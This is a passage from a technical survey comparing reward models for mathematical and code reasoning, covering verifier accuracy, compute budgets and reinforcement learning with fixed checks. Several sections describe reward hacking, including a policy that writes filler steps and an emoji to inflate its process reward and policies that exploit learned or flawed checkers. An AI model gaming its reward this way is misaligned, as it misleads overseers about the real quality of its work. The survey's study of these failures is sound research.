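In the example, the rewards are −0.11 and −1.20, so the advantages are 0.55 and −0.55. A reward for correct verdicts is the same whether an evaluation gives A a 90% or a 60% chance of beating B. LatentRM gives the 90% evaluation a higher reward.

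Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three other reward models from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 43,000 prompts. The table also includes the base model as an untrained judge. Its last two columns are the MATH and Python parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| Reward model (accuracy, %) | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | PPE MATH | PPE Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
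| Scalar, no written evaluation | 71.1 | 65.0 | 76.1 | 59.5 |
| Written evaluation, untrained | 85.0 | 65.5 | 89.0 | 56.9 |
| Written evaluation, reinforcement learning on the ranking | 90.9 | 66.4 | 85.6 | 50.0 |
| Evaluation and scalar score with separate objectives | 89.1 | 65.9 | 92.2 | 61.3 |
| LatentRM | 90.9 | 66.8 | 92.7 | 61.6 |

In mathematics, writing an evaluation before scoring helps a great deal, and most of the gain comes without training. The untrained judge beat the trained scalar model by about 13 points on both benchmarks. Compared with training the two parts with separate objectives, the hidden-variable objective added at most 1.8 points in any column, and each figure comes from a single training run.

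Written reasoning barely helped on code. LatentRM beat the scalar model by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 2.1 on the Python questions, so the absence of written reasoning doesn't seem to explain why reward models do badly on code. A lack of coding data in training can't be the whole reason for the small gains, because the untrained judge did no better. Perhaps a model can easily recompute a count in writing but can't reliably trace what a program does without running it.

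The mathematics comparison is also confounded, because the scalar model scored each answer alone, while the others saw all the candidates together and could compare their final answers. Some of the 13 points may come from that advantage. Wu and colleagues' one-token judge, which reads two answers together but writes nothing, scored 75.7% in mathematics on RM-Bench with a larger Qwen3 model. That is much closer to the scalar model's 71.1% than to the untrained judge's 85.0%, so the writing probably accounts for most of the difference.

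### Solving first or listing criteria

A judge that writes more before giving its verdict isn't always better. Zhang and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in different ways, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on the verdict. One judge solves the problem, then uses its own solution to assess the two answers. Another combines many criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, into one long evaluation.

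On questions with a correct answer, drawn from five benchmarks, the judge that solved the problem first scored 77.7%, the judge that wrote unstructured rationales scored 76.4%, and the judge that listed many criteria scored 71.5%. On questions of preference, the judge that solved the problem first and the judge that listed criteria each scored 71.0%, while the judge that wrote unstructured rationales scored 68.9%.

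So a list of criteria can do harm when only one of them matters. B does as well as A on clarity and tone, and three sections on such qualities can obscure the one sentence about the multiples of 15. The benefit of solving first is small, at 1.3 points, but it fits the correlation between solving and judging. It also suggests a limit, because a judge that can't solve a problem has no solution of its own to compare with, and that may be usual on the hardest problems.

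### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

A judge that correctly prefers response A over response B earns the same reward whether its rationale is that A "sounds more confident" or that B is missing a subtraction. Reinforcement learning then makes both kinds of rationale more likely.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found correct verdicts with flawed critiques more often in other models than in Gemini 2.5 Pro. On general preference pairs from HelpSteer3, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. These rates may be somewhat too high, because critiques were judged against a human annotator's, and one that found a real fault the annotator had missed would count as flawed. The rates could be quite different on mathematics pairs, where a single error usually decides which answer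 is better.

The paper contrasts this with solving mathematics problems, where it found that a right answer almost never follows from bad reasoning. A lucky guess is less likely when the answer could be any number. But the ProcessBench experts often found faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer to harder problems, so the difference between solving and judging is probably smaller than the paper suggests.

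A wrong critique may not matter if the verdict is right. Lee and colleagues found that LatentRM's scalar scores were often in the right order even when the scores written in the evaluation were not. The evaluation evidently contained useful information that its written scores didn't reflect. A critique can therefore help with scoring even if it explains the score poorly. But a judge trained on verdicts that were right by luck may learn patterns that fail on unfamiliar answers.

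### Training on human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* proposes rewarding the critique as well as the verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus λ between 0 and 1 if the critique's main points largely agree with a human's. With λ = 0.5, a judge that prefers A for its extra subtraction gets 1.5, one that prefers A for its tone gets 1, and one that prefers B gets 0. Rewarding good critiques after wrong verdicts made the results worse.

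Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers train another model to predict this reward from the critique, and use its predictions for the remaining data. They keep updating this model as the judge changes, because its predictions otherwise become less accurate. The model outputs a single number without writing anything first, so the method still depends on a scalar reward model, which scores critiques instead of answers.

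The paper reports that adding the critique reward raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. But the seven scores it lists for the improved judge average 63.4%, a gain of 1.9 points. Accuracy rose on every benchmark. The judge also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

The gain was larger when the judges selected programs. A policy with 7 billion parameters solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, with one attempt. When the judge trained only on verdicts chose among 8 attempts, the score fell to 75.0%, but it rose to 86.0% when the judge trained on critiques chose. On 500 MATH problems, the two judges reached 66.0% and 67.6%, respectively. Even so, three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.7% to 68.7% on the seven benchmarks,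 ahead of the judge trained on critiques.

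## What comparisons show when data or computation are held equal

Many of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. Skywork's scalar reward models and the RM-R1 judges, for example, differed in training data as well as in whether they wrote anything before scoring. A controlled comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, and the five explanations then predict different results:

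- If human labels are the problem, the choice of loss should matter little once the labels are correct, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss should work well.
- If relative scores are the wrong target, a classifier or a regression model should beat a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same answers.
- If the loss neglects nearly identical answers, a reward model should gain from training on more pairs like solutions A and B.
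- If one score per solution is too coarse, step labels should help even when the solutions stay the same, as Lightman and colleagues found in their smaller experiment.
- If a reward model must reason first, a generative model should win on the same data. It should still win when the computation that a scalar model saves goes into sampling more answers.

### Ratings against preferences

Ratings and preferences usually come from different datasets, so comparing regression with the Bradley–Terry loss usually means comparing the data too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by collecting both from the same annotators. Three to five people rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, with no option to declare a tie, and said how much better it was. After filtering, 7,118 pairs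 remained.

Every trained model in the table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the last row is that model without reward training. The judges received both answers together.

| Training method | RewardBench overall (%) | RewardBench reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the helpfulness rating | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.9 |
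| Bradley–Terry loss, margin subtracted | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Judge trained to write a justification, then a verdict | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Judge trained to give only the verdict | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Untrained judge | 84.0 | 86.0 |

Overall, the best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model scored almost the same, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter much. On reasoning, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss did best, scoring 2.1 points higher than the regression model trained on helpfulness scores. If relative scores were the main obstacle, one would expect regression to do better there.

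This is a weak test of reasoning, though. RewardBench's mathematics pairs have the format cues described earlier, and the training data consisted of general requests rather than problems with known answers. Differences of a point or two also seem unstable. When the researchers trained on the ratings first and then continued with a Bradley–Terry loss, the ordinary version fell from first to last of the three on reasoning. It scored 95.4%, compared with 95.8% for the subtracted margin and 96.7% for the weighted loss.

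Regression produced scores with a fixed meaning. They mostly stayed between 0 and 4, like the ratings, while the best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer can therefore set a threshold on the regression scores, but these scores didn't rank answers any better than the Bradley–Terry scores did.

Preference labels also capture differences that helpfulness ratings miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. These differences are useful for chat, but between two correct solutions they would mostly reflect style.

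The judge trained on written justifications did worse on reasoning than the judge that gave only a verdict, and slightly worse than the untrained judge. It had learned to imitate free-form explanations that annotators wrote for general preferences. Mahan and colleagues had a similar failure with rationales that a model wrote after seeing the right verdict. Both results are better evidence about imitating someone else's explanation than about working through a problem before scoring an answer.

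### Classifiers and noisy labels

Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier trained on each answer separately, labeled 1 if the answer won its comparison and 0 if it lost. With cross-entropy, the classifier's loss on a pair has the same formula as the term Yuan and colleagues added for their Eurus reward model. But the labels here record wins rather than correctness, so solution C would get a 0 if it lost to A, even though both are right.

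The study covered six language models, two chat datasets, six levels of label noise and four amounts of data, with five random seeds, in more than 12,000 runs. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a fixed numerical representation of each text as input. The researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores, and a simulated annotator picked the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two scores. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The researchers then measured the true score of the answer each reward model chose from 500 candidates.

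The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the classifiers did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels grew. With β fixed at 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs.

None of this involved reasoning tasks. If the pattern carried over to mathematics, it would favor the Bradley–Terry loss for correctness pairs, because checking final answers usually produces few labeling errors. The simulated annotators also chose the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), which is always at least one half. The study therefore doesn't cover cases where most labelers overlook the missing subtraction and choose B, which is the kind of error that matters most if human labels are to blame.

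Sun and colleagues also let the annotator compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt were close in quality. In one test, they ranked ten answers per prompt and paired the middle two. Reward models trained on these pairs often brought no improvement.

Comparing answers to different prompts helped because such answers tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated annotator made fewer labeling mistakes. In mathematics, a fixed check can reliably label solutions like A and B, which are close in wording but not in quality, so most of this advantage would probably disappear.

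### The same correctness labels with different losses

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA project on mathematical reasoning, provides the most relevant test of the loss itself. The training data covered 356,000 problems with six solutions each, mostly from 14 language models. An automatic check labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer from GPT-4o mini. If k of a problem's six solutions are right, there are k(6 − k) ways to pair a right solution with a wrong one, and the researchers averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over all these pairs.

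Eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks, for a total of 64 per problem. The reward model chose among eight drawn at random from the 64, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 draws. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the recipe at a time.

| Recipe (best-of-8 accuracy, %) | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
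| Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs | 67.41 | 69.53 |
| Other losses | 66.79 to 67.33 | 68.66 (cross-entropy) |
| Different starting model | 66.93 | 69.09 |
| Solutions sampled at random | 67.07 | |

At the smaller size, Liu and colleagues also tested the Bradley–Terry loss on separate pairs, cross-entropy and squared error. Training on separate pairs was about as accurate but 3.7 times slower, while cross-entropy and squared error were less accurate. Cross-entropy was also less accurate at the larger size, by 0.9 points. If relative scores were the wrong target for mathematics, cross-entropy should have done best here, since it trains the model to predict whether each solution is correct.

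The differences from changing the loss are small compared with other differences on the same test. Choosing the most common answer among eight solutions scored 64.95%, and at least one of the eight was right 77.21% of the time. Four general-purpose scalar models scored between 61.3% and 62.8%, lower than choosing the most common answer. AceMath's smaller model beat the general models of similar size by about 5 points, several times the largest effect of changing the loss.

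The gap was wider on RewardMATH, where chance is 10%. AceMath's 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% and Skywork's 2024 Llama model 22.2%, although both used a Bradley–Terry loss. According to Liu and colleagues, half of Skywork's training data was mathematics, so a simple shortage of mathematical data doesn't explain the difference. AceMath started from a base model trained for mathematics, and its training data had labels based on correctness and wrong solutions from many sources. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three advantages, but it shows that results can vary widely with the same kind of loss.

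The sampling result bears on the view that the loss neglects nearly identical answers. Automatic checks sometimes mark a right answer wrong because of its format, such as 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. To keep these errors out of the training data, the researchers scored the solutions with an existing reward model and drew wrong solutions only from those with the lowest scores. This also removes many hard negatives like B, because a wrong solution that looks right gets a high score. Accuracy was still 0.34 points higher than with random sampling. Cleaner labels seem to have helped at least as much as harder pairs, though a difference this small could easily be noise.

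### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues kept the data, the Bradley–Terry loss and the base model fixed, and changed only how the model computes its score. They compared explicit reward models, the usual kind with a scalar output, with implicit ones, which use DPO's score, β log(π/π_ref). Earlier work had found that implicit models tend to rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit ones.

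Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to check solutions without becoming much better at generating them. This undermines a common explanation, which is that checking is easier than generating and that an implicit model must learn to generate because raising its score for an answer means making that answer more likely, while an explicit model only has to check. In their result, an implicit model can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one even if its total probability of writing a right answer grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 20, so a policy that found the right answer once in a billion attempts could rank solutions perfectly while still finding it only once in 50 million.

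An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph is thought to be much harder than checking one. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model, but generated no correct cycles.

One proposed explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on exact wording. Suppose the preferred solution in a training pair says "subtract 6". The update makes "subtract" more likely at that point, which can make "remove" less likely because next-token probabilities sum to 1. An equivalent solution that uses "remove" may then score lower. An explicit reward model avoids this if the two versions have similar hidden states.

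In one extreme case, the researchers trained small explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four hand-written answers of each kind. Both types ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, almost always reversing the order.

In one set of reasoning experiments from this work, the researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on RewardMATH. The two types performed about equally well on held-out problems from the same source. The implicit models did worse on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the problems are similar but the solutions are written differently, and did as well or better on code and general chat. This fits the 2024 RM-Bench comparison, in which DPO models and scalar models trained on the same preferences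 were about equally poor at mathematics and code.

A poor result from a DPO-trained policy used as a reward model is not good evidence against the Bradley–Terry loss, because the same loss can generalize quite differently when the score comes from a hidden state. But the experiments compare two kinds of Bradley–Terry model, so they don't explain why explicit reward models have trouble with mathematics and code.

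### Counting the cost of a written check

A generative reward model may judge each solution better than a scalar one and still be a poor use of computation, because the same computation could produce more solutions. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, therefore counted the computation used for both writing and checking solutions. If a generative reward model checks each of N solutions M times, the solutions and checks add up to N(1 + M) long texts. A scalar reward model only reads the solutions, so the total stays at N.

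The scalar verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from correctness labels on solutions to mathematics problems. Its loss was the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over every pair of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, plus a penalty on large scores:

loss = mean of −log σ(r_i − r_j) + (λ/2) · mean of r², with λ = 0.01.

Here i is a correct solution and j is an incorrect one. The penalty centers the scores at zero and keeps them finite. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the correct solution scores about 4.5 higher than the incorrect one.

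The generative verifier was Heimdall, which its developers trained from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. That reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also wrote the solutions.

Montgomery and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations from the structure of the models. Each token requires 8d² + 4dm operations per layer, where d is the width of the hidden state and m the width of the layer's inner network, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. For an average problem from the 2025 AIME, writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. Scoring them all with the scalar verifier took 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2% as many. Checking each of them once with Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶, more than writing them did.

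The difference in time was even larger. On one GPU, writing the 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and writing two checks of each took 3,424 seconds. Scoring was faster because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time.

Much of the gap in computation comes from the size of the models. Heimdall used about 76 times as many operations as the scalar verifier, but it also has about 21 times as many parameters. Writing a check instead of only reading the solution may therefore account for a factor of 3 or 4. A small generative verifier would use much less computation than Heimdall, although it might be less accurate.

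### Combining scores with a majority vote

Montgomery and colleagues tested two ways of combining the scalar scores with a vote. Both group the solutions by final answer:

- A weighted vote adds up the scores in each group and picks the answer with the highest total.
- Pessimistic verification takes the average score in each group and subtracts α ln N / (n + 1), where n is the size of the group and α = 0.5. The penalty is larger for answers that few solutions support.

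Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to the divisibility problem. Three reach 46 and score 0.8 each, four reach 52 and score 0.5 each, and one reaches 30 by guessing and scores 0.9. A plain vote picks 52, and best-of-N selection picks 30. The weighted vote gives 2.4 to 46, 2.0 to 52 and 0.9 to 30, so it picks 46. Pessimistic verification gives 0.54 to 46, 0.29 to 52 and 0.38 to 30, so it also picks 46.

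The table shows the results with 32 solutions per problem. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the other three benchmarks cover mathematics.

| Method of choosing (accuracy, %) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Most common answer | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
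| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The scalar verifier alone did worse than a plain vote on all three mathematics benchmarks, even though it was trained on correctness labels. Combining its scores with the vote improved results on all three and added almost no computation.

The gains over a plain vote are only 0.5 to 2.5 points. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so even 2.5 points is less than one problem. The paper's confidence intervals, about half a point either way, account for the random choice of solutions but not the choice of problems.

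The verifier was given only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning trace before it. A second verifier was trained and used with the traces included, and it was less accurate with every method of choosing among solutions. The extra text apparently made errors harder to detect in one pass.

### Which budgets favor which verifier

The comparison used the 2025 AIME and pessimistic verification for both verifiers. When Heimdall checked each solution once, the scalar verifier did better at every budget tested, up to 128 solutions per problem. With two checks per solution, Heimdall's best setting, the scalar verifier did better below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes on one GPU, and Heimdall did better above that.

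The advantage of up to 15.3% for the scalar verifier, highlighted in the paper's abstract, comes from a time budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is enough to write and score about 16 solutions with the scalar verifier, but to write and check only one or two with Heimdall, which leaves Heimdall little to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could check about four, the advantage shrank to 2.8%.

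Near the crossover, at a budget of about 24 minutes, the two methods are about equally accurate. That is enough time to write 32 solutions and score them, or to write 8 and check each twice. The written checks therefore reach similar accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. This supports the view that reasoning improves judgment, although Heimdall's greater size may explain part of its advantage.

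A developer with little computation available therefore does better to sample more solutions and score them quickly. As the available computation grows, each extra solution adds less, and written checks become worthwhile. Montgomery and colleagues note that the point at which this happens depends on the policy, the size of the verifier and the problems. It could come much earlier for tasks in which each attempt takes a lot of computation, such as a long run by an agent.

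### Reasoning only when a quick score is uncertain

A reward model can also save computation by judging every answer quickly and writing out a check only for the close calls. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu et al., 2026) takes this approach. The saving depends on how many answers need a written check. In the timings above, checking 8 solutions twice took 993 seconds, compared with 3,424 seconds for 32.

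The hybrid's accuracy depends on whether the quick judgments are wrong mainly where the model is unsure. Suppose the quick judgment is right on 76 of 100 mathematics pairs and a written check would be right on 91. These figures are close to what Wu and colleagues' one-token judge and LatentRM scored on RM-Bench. The hybrid sends the 25 least certain pairs to the written check. If those pairs include 15 of the 24 quick mistakes, and the written check gets 22 of the 25 right, the hybrid is right on 88 pairs, gaining 12 of the possible 15 points with a quarter of the written checks. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the 25 pairs include only 6 of them, and the hybrid is right on about 80.

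A preference for a surface feature is especially harmful in a hybrid because it produces confident mistakes. If a quick score puts a boxed 52 three points above an unboxed 46, the Bradley–Terry formula implies 95% confidence in the wrong answer, and the hybrid never checks it. Training on correctness pairs can make this worse because the loss keeps pushing scores apart unless something like the penalty above limits the gap. A hybrid therefore needs quick scores that are both accurate and well calibrated.

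### Which explanations lose ground

These comparisons give the least support to the view that relative scores are the wrong target. Regression did no better than the Bradley–Terry loss on matched general data, and cross-entropy did slightly worse on matched mathematics data. The main evidence for the view is still the Eurus ablation, which used RewardBench's flawed reasoning pairs.

These comparisons support only a narrower version of the claim that a reward model must reason before scoring. Reward models that write out a check first seem to judge each solution better, but when the computation budget is small, it is better spent on generating more solutions and scoring them quickly.

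The AceMath results fit the view that human labels are the problem, because a Bradley–Terry model trained on correctness labels did very well. They don't isolate the effect of the labels, though, since nobody labeled the same solutions by preference. The only evidence on nearly identical answers comes from one small difference in sampling, and none of these studies compares step labels with whole-solution labels on the same data.

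The most useful missing comparison would use one base model and one set of solutions, including programs, labeled for both human preference and correctness. Researchers could train one scalar model on the preference labels, and a second scalar model and a generative model of the same size on the correctness labels, then give all three the same total computation for writing and judging solutions. LatentRM's experiments came close, with one base model and the same training prompts, but they didn't equalize computation or let the scalar model compare the candidates.

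## Whether to train a reasoning policy on a learned reward

Most of the comparisons so far used reward models to rank or choose finished answers. A reward model's errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing toward whatever the model scores highly, including answers it overrates. Some developers therefore avoid learned rewards on problems whose answers a program can check.

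*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues for scoring answers with a program instead of a learned reward. A program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute. A learned reward is only an approximation, so a policy can find answers that get too high a score. The program for the divisibility problem, by contrast, rejects 52 however confident the answer sounds. Developers who know exactly what the program computes can also work out what they are training the policy to do.

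### How over-optimization happens

Over-optimization is the point at which a policy's learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Measuring it with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the judges:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Its score counted as the true quality of an answer.
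2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimized a policy against each smaller model's score, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

- best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
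- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_start) over the new policy's answers. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. In best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to 0 when d = 4. The divergence, d², is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about N = 150 and the return to 0 at about N = 24 million. Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-N gold score using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held at N = 60,000.

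Larger reward models and more training pairs raised the gold score that a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models did little better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which Stiennon and colleagues also used, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

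Random errors in the reward model aren't enough to explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has a third of the variance of the quality. If both are normally distributed, on average three quarters of any rise in the score comes from higher quality and the rest from noise, so the true quality still goes up. The policy must therefore be finding a kind of answer that the reward model systematically overrates, such as wrong solutions with a boxed result.

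These experiments used general requests, GPT-3 models and labels without random errors, so a developer can't use them to predict when a mathematics policy will start to get worse. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall in direct policy optimization. A more robust reward model may delay the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, report that training one model on both the Bradley–Terry loss and ratings of several qualities makes its score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data.

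### DeepSeek-R1's reasons for using rules

DeepSeek made the best-known decision against learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward was the sum of two fixed checks. One compared the final answer with the known answer or, for code, ran the program on test cases. The other checked that the reasoning was between the required markers. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

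DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a learned reward on reasoning tasks, whether it scores whole solutions or individual steps. Policies exploited such rewards during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the whole process.

R1-Zero's result shows that fixed checks can be enough for very large gains, but the report has no matching run with a learned reward, so we can't tell whether one would have done worse. The direct evidence of exploitation comes from a different setting, in which DeepSeek trained a policy on a reward model for helpfulness. The reward went up while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, went down. DeepSeek had trained that reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them on reasoning questions. Its failure is a good reason not to train a model to program using a general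 helpfulness score, but it is only weak evidence about reward models trained on correctness pairs, like AceMath's.

DeepSeek still used the helpfulness model, but only briefly. R1's last training stage ran for 1,700 steps, with fixed checks for reasoning throughout and preference rewards for general requests only in the final 400. Over that stage, scores on two chat benchmarks rose, from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard. Accuracy on the AIME went from 78.1% to 79.8%, so the preference reward did no visible harm to mathematics. The chat scores may overstate the improvement, because both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and the labels for the helpfulness model came from a language model that used ArenaHard's prompt format.

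### Adding a learned score to a fixed check

A developer can easily add a learned reward to a fixed check of the answer. *Tülu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested this on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. One set of runs gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A second set added a reward model's score. The researchers tried six penalty strengths for each version.

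Using the check alone gave better accuracy on GSM8K than adding the reward model's scores, which also made the results noisier, especially on the average over other tests. The paper advises, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM." Solutions A and C suggest why. Both earn 10 points, but a reward model trained on general preferences may score them a point or two apart for reasons of style, and the policy then learns the style. However, the test covers only one easy dataset, and the general reward model had learned from UltraFeedback's chat preferences.

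The training algorithm in *Tülu 3* needs a value model, which predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. Starting it from the same reward model gave the best accuracy on GSM8K and the best overall average. A mistake in the value model mostly makes training less efficient, whereas a mistake in the reward changes what the policy is trained to do.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran the more relevant test, because their reward models had learned from correctness and not from preferences. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward was a fixed check of the final answer, either alone or with a learned score added. (The process reward model had learned from labels estimated from continuations.)

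| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.90 |
| Fixed check only | 30.58 |
| Check and outcome verifier | 30.57 |
| Check and process reward, after one pass over the data | 11.16 |
| Check and process reward, clipped | 30.30 |
| Check and process reward, as differences | 30.68 |
| Check and process reward, clipped and as differences | 31.44 |

The outcome verifier made no difference because its score estimates whether the answer is right, which the check already determines exactly.

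The process reward did a great deal of harm because it gave the policy a positive score at the end of every step, so longer solutions received more reward. A correct final answer had a weight of 5, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each outweighed it. The policy soon learned to write filler. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then single words and an emoji, and received a total reward of 146.42.

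Two changes to the sum removed the incentive to add filler. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.6 gets -0.2, so filler can't raise the total. The other change gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Suppose A's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The first gets 0.1, the second gets its full 0.8 because the last step's score is left out, and the last gets only the result of the check. The rewards from the scores add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

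With both changes, the policy was 0.86 points more accurate than with the check alone. This is about the size of the sampling error if the test had 5,000 problems, as the percentages suggest. But adding the repaired process reward improved nearly every measure across six policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so the gain is probably real but small. The original failure came more from adding up the process reward model's scores than from how it scored real solutions.

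### Where fixed checks fail

The case for fixed checks assumes that the checks are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that both rule-based checkers and small language models used as checkers systematically accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. The paper's rule-based checker tests whether the boxed answer is numerically equal to the known one. A checker like that could easily reject a correct solution that boxes "forty-six" instead of 46, or one that never boxes its answer.

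How much such errors matter depends on whether the policy can predict them. Suppose a check randomly rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.05. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.85, but right answers still earn more, so training should mostly just slow down. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues similarly that training is robust to erroneous rewards.

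Systematic errors are different because the policy can learn from them. If a check rejects "forty-six", the policy learns to write 46, which is harmless. But a check that accepts any response containing the number 46 would reward a list of all the numbers below 100. The policy can over-optimize a program just as it can over-optimize a reward model. Wen and colleagues' policy over-optimized a reward that consisted of two simple tests.

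Checking the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Solution D, whose counting errors cancel, gets the same reward as solution A, and ProcessBench's experts found many like it among solutions to the hardest problems. Training on such solutions could make a policy better at reaching known answers than at reasoning, which would matter most for problems with no known answer.

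A reward based on checking answers directly can still cover too few skills, even if every check is correct. In *Tülu 3*, the training answers were checked directly, but the reward covered only a few skills, and policies that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all the tests.

Other tasks can't be fully checked automatically. A proof in prose has no final number to compare, and a research question may have no known answer. A coding agent's patch can pass the tests and still be unmaintainable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers couldn't build a reliable reward for writing, and calls extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks an open problem.

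A program can check some instructions, such as a word limit, but not others, such as a request for a polite letter. *VerIF* (2025) used programs for the first kind and a language model for the second. With programs alone, the policy did much worse than with both, probably because no program could check about 78% of the constraints. With the language model judging everything, the reward rose faster during training but the policy still ended up worse than with both, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the judge.

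### Rubrics

A rubric extends the same idea to tasks such as proofs. It is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a language model decides whether the answer meets each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls the result a semi-verifiable reward. The score is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Negative weights penalize faults, and the highest possible reward is 1. Suppose the divisibility problem asks for a proof, and the rubric has four criteria:

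- counts the multiples of 3 and of 5 correctly (weight 2)
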